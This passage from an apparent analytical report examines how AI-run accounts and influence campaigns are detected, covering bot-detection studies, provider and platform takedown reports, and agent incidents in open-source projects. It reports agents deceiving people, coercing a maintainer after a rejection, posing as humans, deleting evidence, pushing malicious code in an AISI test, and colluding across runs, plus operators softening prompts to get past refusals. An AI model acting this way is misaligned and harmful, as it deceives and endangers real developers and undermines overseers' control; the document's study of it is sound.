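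Of the 225 people recruited, 86 participated actively. They listed suspected bots at the end of each day, and nobody told them whether they were right. La Gatta and colleagues combined the lists, giving more weight to participants who had reported more accurately.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' combined reports | 67% | 51% | 64.5% |
| Best detector trained only on older data | 56% | 60% | 55.8% |
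| Best single detector after training on this experiment | 74% | 71% | 71.9% |
| Best combination of detectors | 83% | 68% | 77.7% |
| Best combination of detectors and participants | 87% | 68% | 79.5% |

The participants were more accurate than any detector trained only on older Twitter accounts. Detectors became more accurate than the participants after training on accounts from the experiment, but a platform would not have comparable training data at the start of a new campaign.

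Adding human reports to the detectors helped very little. The published precision and recall are consistent with a test on 166 accounts (the 80 bots and the 86 active participants). If that was the test set, the most accurate of the four ways of adding human reports reduced the number of people wrongly flagged from eleven to eight and found no additional bots. The other three were less accurate than the best combination of detectors alone. Even this gain depended on knowing how reliable each participant was, which a platform would have to learn by auditing past reports.

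La Gatta and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because people and the detectors trained on older data agreed on only about half of the accounts. They infer that the two rely on different cues. However, those detectors performed close to chance, so they would often disagree with people whatever cues people used.

The participants' main weakness was that they never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the 80 bots. Some results by subgroup are hard to believe. For example, people with master's degrees had an F1 score of 0.07 and those with less education had 0.54, yet men and women both scored about 0.45, even though 72 of the 86 participants had master's degrees.

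### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used undisclosed accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview to test how persuasive language models were. Unlike participants in a laboratory study, the forum's members did not know they were in an experiment. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The forum had over 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

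*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), a later analysis of the comments, counts 34 accounts. The released archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 of them, while The Express Tribune reports more than 1,700 comments. For each post, the experimenters' software generated sixteen replies and had a language model choose the best. In one version of the experiment, the writing model also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had inferred from their posting history. The experimenters said they checked every comment by hand, so the accounts had less autonomy than the AI agents described earlier.

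Jaidka and Ahmed found that the accounts claimed a demographic, professional or experiential identity in 43% of the comments. These identities included a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad.

The researchers wrote to the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April. Their announcement, which survives in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025), lists 13 accounts still active and says that Reddit had already removed others for breaking its terms of service. If there were 34 in total, Reddit had removed 21. The announcement doesn't explain what prompted the removals, so Reddit may have recognised AI writing or only some cruder sign of a fake account.

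There is only weak evidence that the members were completely fooled. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so members rarely saw one of these accounts twice in the same discussion. The forum's Rule 3 also made members wary of accusing anyone, so some may have had doubts and kept quiet. The moderators had to explain that the rule did not apply to discussing the accounts in the announcement. Jaidka and Ahmed later found that the AI comments contained more appeals to authority and expressed disagreement more often than human ones, but a reader who saw a single comment could not have noticed a pattern across hundreds.

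PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the researchers found AI posts three to six times more persuasive than human ones, a figure from a draft they never published. A delta shows that someone who had asked for counterarguments accepted one, which is little evidence of lasting changes of mind or of effects on people who did not ask. The archive omits which model and which version of the experiment produced each comment, so outsiders can't check whether personal targeting explains the difference in persuasiveness.

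A later trial suggests the opposite. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) studied 1,422 people whose chat assistant was meant to argue covertly for one side on universal basic income, and compared them with groups that received no such campaign or a single attempt. Only 44% of the covert group had even one conversation in which the assistant made the case, so the weak result may partly reflect how rarely the subject came up.

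The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on people who had not consented. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments approved by the ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting it again.

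The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future studies. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university still stood by its approval of the study. It told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the study "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university then told 404 Media the results would not be published.

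The researchers were right that warning each person would have made it impossible to measure how unsuspecting people react, but that doesn't explain why they did not ask the moderators first. Their assurance that they had screened out harmful comments is also unconvincing, since they let through an invented first-person account of statutory rape.

### Cues, practice and false accusations

People rely heavily on style. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, 27% of the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts concerned language, such as typos or slang, and 23% concerned conversational flow. Interrogators were right more often when they cited something the witness did not know, or how directly the witness handled questions. Small talk was the most common approach, used in 61% of games. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models' training data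 contains so much about both.

Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, but few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. The students in the Mastodon study named perfect grammar, rigid structure, odd phrasing and too many emojis or hashtags as signs of a bot, but Radivojevic and colleagues did not test whether these signs were accurate. Expectations misled some interrogators, who took ELIZA for a person because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

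People who share a physical setting can ask about it to help identify bots. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle-school students played a chat game in which three students faced three bots, each imitating one of them. The share of correct votes rose from 79% on the first day to 87% on the second, even though the bots had more personal information by then, but the increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). Random voting would have been right 60% of the time in the first round, because three of the five other players were bots. Students could also easily recognise the bot imitating them. Messages that tested what the bots could not know, such as the colour of the classroom wall, rose from 3% to 15% of the total.

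In Jones and Bergen's tests, students picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human 69% of the time, so sharing a campus gave them limited protection. Contributors to an online project don't share a campus, and an agent can read the project's public record as well as they can.

Warning people that machines are present does not seem to be enough, since participants in the Mastodon study and the Turing tests all knew this. In Jones and Bergen's tests, neither greater knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use improved accuracy. La Gatta and colleagues found no improvement over five days without feedback. The school game revealed everyone's identity at the end, which may be why its players seemed to learn. La Gatta and colleagues also cite a quiz called Spot the Troll, which made people better at telling real accounts from inauthentic ones. Practice with feedback looks promising,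 but how long the benefit would last as models change is unclear.

Training people to be suspicious does harm if it leads them to accuse other people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges who talked to one partner at a time took GPT-4 for a machine in 46% of chats and real people for machines in 33%. On a site where 1% of accounts were agents, accusations with those error rates would be right about 1.4% of the time, hardly better than the 1% expected from accusing accounts at random. Schumacher and colleagues note that people on an ordinary site are less suspicious than people in a laboratory, though users of a forum that has just discovered hidden bots may be more like people in a laboratory.

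On DartPost, all five reports on the first day were wrong. By the end, participants had reported 77 accounts, 35 of which belonged to people. Precision rose from 58% for accounts with at least one report to 67% for those with at least three, then fell to 61% for those with at least five. Some people evidently look like bots to several observers, just as text detectors repeatedly flag some people's writing as machine-made. A moderator who treats a fifth report as confirmation could therefore easily ban a person.

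## What takedown reports show and leave out

Social platforms and AI providers hold records that users and moderators cannot see. When these companies remove a deceptive network, some publish a takedown report on what they found. These reports are the main public evidence of how operators use AI in real campaigns.

### From a first lead to removal

An investigation starts with a lead, such as an automatic alert, something odd that an analyst notices or a tip from outside. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found seven through its own detection and investigations. Tips led it to the other two, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner and one from OpenAI.

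Investigators then look for everything else the same operator controls. In one of the nine cases, supposedly local news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. About 70 sites shared hosting under a single operator account. Each had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts, most of them created in June and July 2025, commented on the posts. Anthropic could also see the requests sent to its model Claude, all of which specified the same output format.

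The next step is attribution, which may be only partial. Anthropic traced the sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not determine which clients had paid for the articles, and it found no evidence that a government directed them. It banned the account and shared identifying details so that other companies could act.

Meta starts from the accounts on its own platforms. It removes networks for using false identities together, regardless of what they post, and watches for attempts to return. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mainly covers the first half of the year, often identifies the people behind a network only as "actors in Iran" or "individuals based in Israel".

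An AI provider such as Anthropic may see a campaign while people are still planning it, but loses sight of the material once they post it elsewhere. A platform usually sees the campaign only after its content has begun to circulate. In Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), an OpenAI investigator explained that the company could connect a set of tweets to a set of web articles only because it had seen how the operators used AI.

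Anthropic describes reach with the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. The scale largely measures how far content travels between communities and platforms, so a middling score doesn't require a large audience. Anthropic rated a fake-news operation in Bangladesh Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them.

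### October 2026: campaigns behind false fronts

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian campaign called Dark Clark and an Iranian one called Bogus Bylines. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did its research in good faith, without knowing whom they worked for. These recruits, rather than a model, seem to have produced much of what the centre published.

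The operators of one influence campaign used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they mostly used it to write progress reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI rated the campaign Category Five, the highest rating it had given to any operation it had disrupted. Part of the evidence that the campaign succeeded comes from what the operators told their superior, and they had a reason to exaggerate.

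The Iranian campaign was closer to the usual idea of a fake persona. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles. People still had to pitch these articles to real publications, whose editors decided how many readers each persona reached.

### The New York Times investigation of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times published an investigation by Frenkel, Tan and Volz into fake accounts run by AI agents. According to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary published by ChinaTechNews, operators in Iran, China and Israel combined freely available Chinese models with agent software. Hundreds of agents created accounts, posted and coordinated with each other on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. American officials and security researchers said the Iranian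 and Chinese campaigns had state backing, and the Times linked two Israeli campaigns to private companies. *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), an Anadolu news agency story carried by The Express Tribune, retells the investigation and does not independently confirm it.

The Iranian campaign is almost certainly one that Meta had described three weeks earlier. In both descriptions, accounts posing as Americans living in large cities posted memes critical of Republicans and tagged journalists and politicians. The newspaper's figure of nearly 80,000 followers also matches Meta's 79,400.

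Meta, however, removed only four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. It described human operators who used them and said that AI had generated some of the content. Meta also wrote in the same report that it had not yet seen attackers use agentic AI "extensively at scale". Meta cannot see software running on an operator's own computers, so the officials may have had evidence that Meta lacked. But the evidence Meta has published supports only an AI-assisted campaign, and the claim that agents ran it rests on the newspaper's sources.

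The campaign's audience was unusually large for a state-backed operation. Meta told Axios that the campaign had "moderate" reach and "meaningful but limited" engagement (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026). The operators also messaged prominent politicians and news outlets to propose joint content, without success.

Officials said little about the Chinese campaign except that it had experimented with the same approach, so its size, audience and degree of autonomy are unknown.

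The clearest example of a model controlling accounts came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It used DeepSeek, a free Chinese model, to control thousands of accounts, which responded to posts about Israel's coming election. Co-founder Maor Sellek called this a safety experiment and acknowledged that the company should have told the platforms. Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts. There is no public record of how often IntelEye's staff intervened or how many real people the accounts reached.

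IntelEye's accounts may have reached the third level of the four-level scale by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, at which groups of agents adjust to the response they get with less supervision. None of the three countries' campaigns shows evidence of the fourth level, at which agents revise a campaign's goals themselves.

### What operators asked Claude to do

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more detail about the division of labour between people and the model. The table summarises its nine influence cases.

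| Operation | Known size | What Claude did | What people did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio campaign, Central African Republic | One station and several Telegram channels | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Chose topics and talking points | 4 |
| French advertising agency | 70 sites and over 320 X accounts | Wrote and slanted articles | Designed the process | 2 |
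| Turkish company's platform for Malaysian politics | About 1,000 X accounts | Built and helped run the system | Set targets and numbers of fake views | 2 |
| Writers for Russian state media | Four Claude users | Drafted articles and captions | Edited and published them | Not given |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Three Claude users | Wrote plans, manuals and posts | Set the doctrine and aims | 3 |
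| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One person with 29 Claude accounts | Wrote stories in batches | Wrote the software and set the themes | 3 |
| Iranian opposition in exile | At least four people | Imitated an activist and wrote posts | Reviewed and approved content | 2 |
| Political posts in Kenya | One person | Wrote posts 50 at a time | Supplied messages and hashtags | 1 |
| Campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates | About 300 accounts | Wrote briefings, reports and testimony | Set the mission and paid for the network | 3 |

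In most of these cases, Claude did the work of a writer, programmer or office assistant under someone's direction. The Bangladeshi operation needed little supervision once it was running. Its software repeatedly requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions, and another program queued the finished videos for publication. The system was highly automated but had little autonomy, because it produced fixed batches by following the same instructions each time.

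The exiled opposition's operation, which Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, came closest to an agent passing as a person. Its members shared an AI agent with long-term memory files, had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, and told it that it was now him. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved, but it does not say whether any grew suspicious. The case is a real-world counterpart to the test in which Wellyanto and colleagues imitated a team member to his friends.

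That agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, but the operation had a committee and several levels of review. The Emirati campaign also relied on standing instructions, giving Claude the same document in hundreds of sessions. Providers can search for the distinctive text in such files.

Claude refused some requests, including one to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then switched to claims from anonymous sources. In Malaysia, the operators responded to refusals by softening their wording and continuing the same project. Refusals alone would have stopped individual outputs but not the campaigns.

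Most of the material drew little or no real engagement. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The material reached the most people through radio stations and state broadcasters that already had listeners. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one official, but the service included manufacturing views, and Anthropic could not verify the figures.

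### Networks that Meta removed in 2026

Meta found that every coordinated network in its August 2026 report used generative AI, at least for profile pictures. The table lists six of these networks. The follower counts for Facebook Pages and Instagram profiles may overlap, since the same account can follow both.

| Origin and main target | Accounts removed | Page followers | Instagram followers | AI use described | How Meta found it |
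|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain, aimed at France and Africa | 14, plus 24 Pages | 184,200 | 5,400 | Not specified | Not stated |
| Israel, aimed at several countries | 1,259, plus 4 Pages | 32,500 | 248,000 | Automated comments | Regional investigation |
| Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | None given | 79,400 | Some of the content | Internal investigation |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | 111, plus 7 Pages | 23,600 | 77,200 | Images and videos | Not stated |
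| Ukraine and Bulgaria, aimed at Europe and the United States | 88 | None given | 500 | News articles | Not stated |
| Russia, aimed mainly at France | 15, plus 9 Pages | 200 | 200 | Whole personas, including video | Information from OpenAI |

The Russian network had some of the most elaborate personas but almost no followers. It promoted an invented research institute, the International Burke Institute, through fictional analysts and journalists who appeared in AI-generated videos as well as photographs. Its operators spent about $6,400 on advertising. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company's investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and from there found a website full of copied and misattributed research.

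The network run from France and Spain had far more followers, and paid advertising helped attract them. It spent about $21,400 on ads, starting with patriotic ones that had no overt politics, and later showed political posts to the people who had followed its Pages. Across these six cases, networks with more elaborate AI personas did not have larger audiences. The networks differ in budget, country and age, so they can't show what AI contributed, but they do show that a convincing persona is not enough to attract followers.

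Follower counts are also a poor measure of a real audience. The Israeli network made its main accounts look popular by using clusters of automated accounts to write relevant comments under their posts. Meta believes the network worked for several clients, and its operators chose the brands and messages. The listed targets don't include Israel, so the network is probably not part of IntelEye's election experiment, but it could be the second Israeli campaign in the New York Times story.

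Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network at an earlier stage. According to The Record, the network had about 300 accounts and Pages, and its Instagram personas had about 41,000 followers, though real users mostly ignored them. The personas were supposed to build relationships before introducing political messages. Meta found them through their coordinated behaviour and links to earlier Iranian operations.

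OpenAI reported smaller campaigns in the same period. Its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. One group produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, which Americans were already debating.

The most worrying discovery for account classification was a store of about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts created in Pakistan. Meta believes someone was letting them age for later use. A large supply of old accounts would weaken the age signal that Katyal's history model relies on.

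### The 2025 service that let a model choose when to react

In 2025, Anthropic described a more automated form of account management, in which a commercial service used Claude to run political personas for clients in different countries. The AI Incident Database preserves a news article about the service. Claude wrote replies in each persona's voice and native language and prepared prompts for image generators. It also decided when each account should comment on, like or share a real user's post. Anthropic identified at least four campaigns.

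The service operated more than 100 accounts, which interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of its posts went viral, but it aimed for steady, long-term contact, so virality is a poor test of whether it worked. People still decided what the personas stood for and which clients to serve, while Claude made the moment-to-moment choices.

Most AI use that providers reported in 2025 was more ordinary. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, summarised a Google report on its Gemini model (FDD, 2025). Iranian users had asked about political and economic issues, and Chinese users had researched current events in the United States, apparently to plan campaigns. These queries happen before any persona has posted, so they are some evidence of intentions but can't be used to count accounts or measure their audience.

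Many of the newer operations in these reports used AI only for writing or office work. Differences in the cases each company happens to see and publish explain this better than a fall in autonomy after 2025. The persona service relied on a provider that could read its instructions, while the agent-run campaigns in the New York Times story used models that anyone can download.

### Why the reports give no miss rate

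Suppose that *N* operations exist. A company detects a share *d* of them and publishes a share *p* of those it detects. The number in its reports is then

published cases = *N* × *d* × *p*

Nine published cases could mean that nine operations existed and the company caught and published them all, or equally that 900 existed and the company caught 2% and published half of those. Nothing in the reports shows which is true.

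Large detection figures also leave out the accounts that a platform misses. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, a Meta official said that the company had disabled more than two billion fake accounts that year and had found over 99% of them before any user reported them. That percentage is a share of the accounts Meta caught, so it would be the same if Meta had missed another billion.

Meta also concludes that behavioural detection remains effective against AI-enabled operations, because behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis identified the networks it removed. Those removals would not include any network that all three methods missed. Meta found the Burke Institute network only after receiving information from OpenAI, which shows that it sometimes needs outside help.

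The share that companies publish changes over time too. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Meta (2025) announced in August that it was changing its report's format. Its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) then combined two quarters and covered fraud and AI threats alongside influence operations. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would publish twice a year from 2026. A rise or fall in the number of published networks over this period is therefore weak evidence of how many existed.

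Careless operators are also easier to detect. The Iranian users in Anthropic's report repeatedly told Claude their institutions, jobs and locations, and left official branding on their documents. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an operation that used ChatGPT to write what looked like marketing material for its own fake social media campaigns, and the material's description of them matched the operation's online activity. Yang and Menczer found the botnet they studied because it had posted ChatGPT's refusals. The published cases therefore probably make operators as a whole look less competent than they are.

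An operator who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with a provider. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Klein of Anthropic said that some operators had moved to open models after the company's safeguards or bans became too much trouble. A fall in reported misuse of Claude could therefore mean that the misuse had stopped or that it had moved to open models.

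Comparing two companies' lists might seem to offer a way around the problem. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches. If one company finds *n*₁ operations, another finds *n*₂ and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

If one company lists 20 operations, another lists 15, and five appear on both lists, the capture-recapture estimate is 60 operations in total (20 × 15 ÷ 5). But the method assumes that each company found its cases independently, and these companies exchange tips. If the second company found three of the shared cases only because of a tip, it found 12 cases independently, two of them shared, and the estimate doubles to 120. Both estimates leave out operations that neither company could ever detect.

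### Little added reach, or successes nobody sees

Some researchers and officials doubt that AI has made influence campaigns much more effective. A review of the 2024 American election in the AI Incident Database found that Russia, Iran and China had used AI mainly to produce more content, often of low quality, and that foreign campaigns had achieved no measurable results. The 2026 cases partly fit that view. Most of the operations Anthropic reported attracted few real readers, and the widest reach came from broadcasters with existing audiences. Even a large readership would not prove that anyone changed their mind. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect on public opinion as an open question, even though AI can raise both the quantity and quality of campaigns.

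But small audiences are partly a result of the takedowns. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build a following, so their reach when removed doesn't show how large they would have become. Researchers may also have missed operations sophisticated enough to avoid detection, according to the same election review.

Dark Clark is the best evidence that campaigns can succeed unnoticed. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the operators' updates to their superiors gave information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia. OpenAI would not have had this evidence if the operators had written the updates themselves or used a model on their own computers. The campaign also supports the sceptics, because its reach depended less on AI than on an invented organisation, real employees and, by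 the operators' account, news outlets that picked up false stories.

The published cases therefore support only the conclusion that easily produced text and convincing personas did not by themselves win large audiences for the operators who got caught. They don't establish that AI adds little reach, because the most successful operators may be missing from the data. To measure how many accounts a platform misses, researchers need either accounts whose true nature is known beforehand, as in an enforcement audit, or a thorough investigation of a random sample that includes accounts nobody suspects.

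Even a complete list of coordinated networks would leave out agents that work alone, such as one that proposes changes to a software library from a single account.

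## Case reports from open-source projects and other volunteer communities

Volunteer projects are open to autonomous agents because they accept work from strangers by design. Anyone can propose a change to most open-source software, or edit most Wikipedia articles, without proving who they are. Members judge newcomers by their work. A contributor whose first fixes are good may get quicker reviews, then harder tasks, and eventually permission to approve other people's changes. An agent that writes good fixes can earn the same trust without anyone learning who controls it.

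People exploited this weakness before AI agents could. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to XZ Utils, a compression library included in most versions of Linux. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained that the library's only maintainer was too slow and urged him to share the work. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 added a backdoor into computers that used the library. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it because remote log-ins on a test machine took about half a second too long.

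Projects with so few reviewers are also easy to overload, because an agent can write proposals much faster than a volunteer can check them. Gooding warns in *UK Cyber Test* that such projects may struggle if agents repeat one approach across many repositories (the online folders where projects keep their code).

### Kai Gritun and the spread of small proposals

In February 2026, a GitHub account named Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks. The security company Socket reported that several major projects had accepted the account's changes. The account's profile did not mention AI, but its emails to maintainers did. In one, it introduced itself to Nolan Lawson, a maintainer of the database PouchDB, as an autonomous AI agent and offered to work on his projects.

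The account made 103 requests across 95 repositories, so at least 87 of them received exactly one. Most maintainers therefore saw a single proposal from an unfamiliar person, which is ordinary. Only someone who looked at the account's activity across the whole site could see the volume. If each review took 20 minutes, the account used about 34 hours of volunteers' time in two weeks, though the burden on any single project would have been small.

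High volume doesn't prove that an account is an agent, either. The people Neil suspects of using Claude to build up their CVs could also submit many small fixes to unrelated projects.

The account is hard to classify because its emails disclosed that an agent was involved, but its pull requests and profile did not. An operator determined to deceive would probably not have sent the emails. But the maintainers deciding whether to accept the code needed the information more than those receiving offers of help, and they were less likely to have it. It is also unclear how much a person was involved in choosing the projects or checking the code before the agent submitted it.

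### A public attack after a refusal

In the same month, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request to matplotlib with a small speed improvement. Its website described it as an OpenClaw agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, saw that description and closed the pull request because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Anthropic describes the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision, and treats the case as a real-world warning about autonomous agents.

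The agent's website disclosed that it was an AI, so Shambaugh did not need to detect it. He rejected its contribution because of that disclosure, which gives other operators a reason not to disclose. The blog post also made refusing a contribution personally riskier. A maintainer who expects a public attack after each rejection may start accepting doubtful changes or stop reviewing altogether.

Someone claiming to be the operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that the agent had run with little supervision. Outsiders can't verify this, so they can't be sure whether the agent attacked him on its own or because a person prompted it to. Li ran into the same problem on Moltbook.

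### An established contributor's account in Fedora

Kai Gritun and MJ Rathbun were newcomers, but the agent that worked in the Fedora Project, which produces a version of Linux, between April and June 2026 used an established contributor's account. The account's owner said his credentials had been compromised. An agent using such an account doesn't have to earn trust, because other members already associate the name with years of good work.

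Such a case is hard for a project to resolve even after members notice something wrong, because an agent run by a thief could leave the same public record as one run by the account's owner. The two cases need different responses. Resetting the credentials and cancelling open sessions would shut out a thief, but would not stop an owner from giving the new credentials to an agent. Log-in records could help tell the cases apart, since a thief will often connect from an unfamiliar device or place unless they have taken over the owner's computer.

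The project must also decide which past changes to trust. When a newcomer's account turns out to be deceptive, reviewers can recheck everything it submitted. With a compromised account, they need to establish when the agent took over, and the account's history may not show this if the agent's early work was competent. Reviewers would then have to either recheck years of honest work or guess the date of the takeover.

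### An agent among Wikipedia's editors

Most Wikipedia edits appear immediately, so an agent's work can affect readers before other volunteers check it. In March 2026, 404 Media reported on an agent called Tom, which had written and edited articles on the English Wikipedia. When suspicious editors questioned the account, the agent acknowledged that it was an AI. Editors then blocked it because its operator did not have the approval that the site requires for running a bot. Like MJ Rathbun, the agent responded with blog posts complaining about its treatment.

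Asking directly worked here because the agent answered honestly. Whether an agent does so depends on its model, instructions and goal. An agent whose task requires a human persona may confidently lie when asked the same question, as AISI's test showed.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some AI agents targeted real people during tests meant to measure how well they could break into computers. In these capture-the-flag exercises, each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran seven models on two such networks, for a total of 122 runs.

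To measure the models' full abilities, AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. Its staff did not tell the agents to leave outside websites or people alone, and its monitoring could not block actions in real time. The public uses the models under different conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed the agents online, so they did not escape from their test environment.

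Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

In some runs, AISI's instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route into the network. This made the task very difficult or impossible to complete within the rules, and according to Gooding it affected the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. The mistake does not fully explain the agents' unsanctioned actions, because they also took such actions in runs where they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

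The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the web for terms related to the fictional network, and coincidental matches led it to two real developers and a public software project unrelated to AISI. It wrongly concluded that a machine in the test network would download the project's next release. It then submitted a bug fix that concealed malicious code and emailed the developers, posing as a human user of the software.

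A GitHub user with no role in the test became suspicious, ran the code inside an isolated container (a sealed-off part of a computer), and publicly warned the maintainer that it was malicious. The test briefly let the agent run commands inside the container, but the agent did not escape or obtain any credentials.

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Mythos 5 telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts, removed evidence from the record of its changes and said the malicious code was an accident. A second account then joined the discussion, posing as an independent user. In AISI's anonymised version of this account's comment, which the software company WorkOS reproduced, the invented user complained that the bug caused problems every day, claimed to have checked the code and found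 no malware, and asked for the change to go through. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent timed its endorsements to look like feedback from separate people.

One person warned against the change, and two accounts defended it. The maintainer judged the code rather than counting opinions, concluded that it contained malware and closed the pull request. The agent was still arguing for the change when it reached its text limit and the run ended.

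AISI instead found out through a general alert for unusual traffic, which had nothing to do with fake identities. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour and then reviewed all 122, which contained 212,840 messages. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people paying attention, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

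Some agents in separate runs also found each other on GitHub. They left instructions, offered to cooperate and reused each other's accounts, although nobody had told them to work together. An outside investigator looking for hidden links between accounts could easily have mistaken this for a network planned by one operator. GitHub later suspended one of the shared accounts, and Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human. Gooding does not explain what prompted the suspension, so it is unclear whether automated detection played a part.

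AISI reported no evidence of real-world harm, but some effects remain unknown. The agent used invented names to send five file transfers, two of which contained malicious code, and AISI could not establish whether the recipients opened them. In August, AISI was also unsure when or to what extent the agent had treated its targets as real. AISI and Anthropic spent the following months on that question.

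### What the October investigations concluded

Anthropic's first public response was restrained: according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. Its judgement was much harsher by 23 October, when AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines what the behaviour shows about the model, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The company had not seen such manipulation of real people in any earlier incident or internal test.

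Anthropic replayed the record of the most serious run many times without real internet access, changing parts of it to see what affected the model's behavior. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the record. That figure fell to 13% when Anthropic added a remark about possible harm to real people to the model's earlier reasoning. In replays that started in the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped by itself only 2% of the time, or 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested that "momentum" builds up once an attack is under way.

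Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested a similar question with a different method in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During a long task, the software occasionally has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation.

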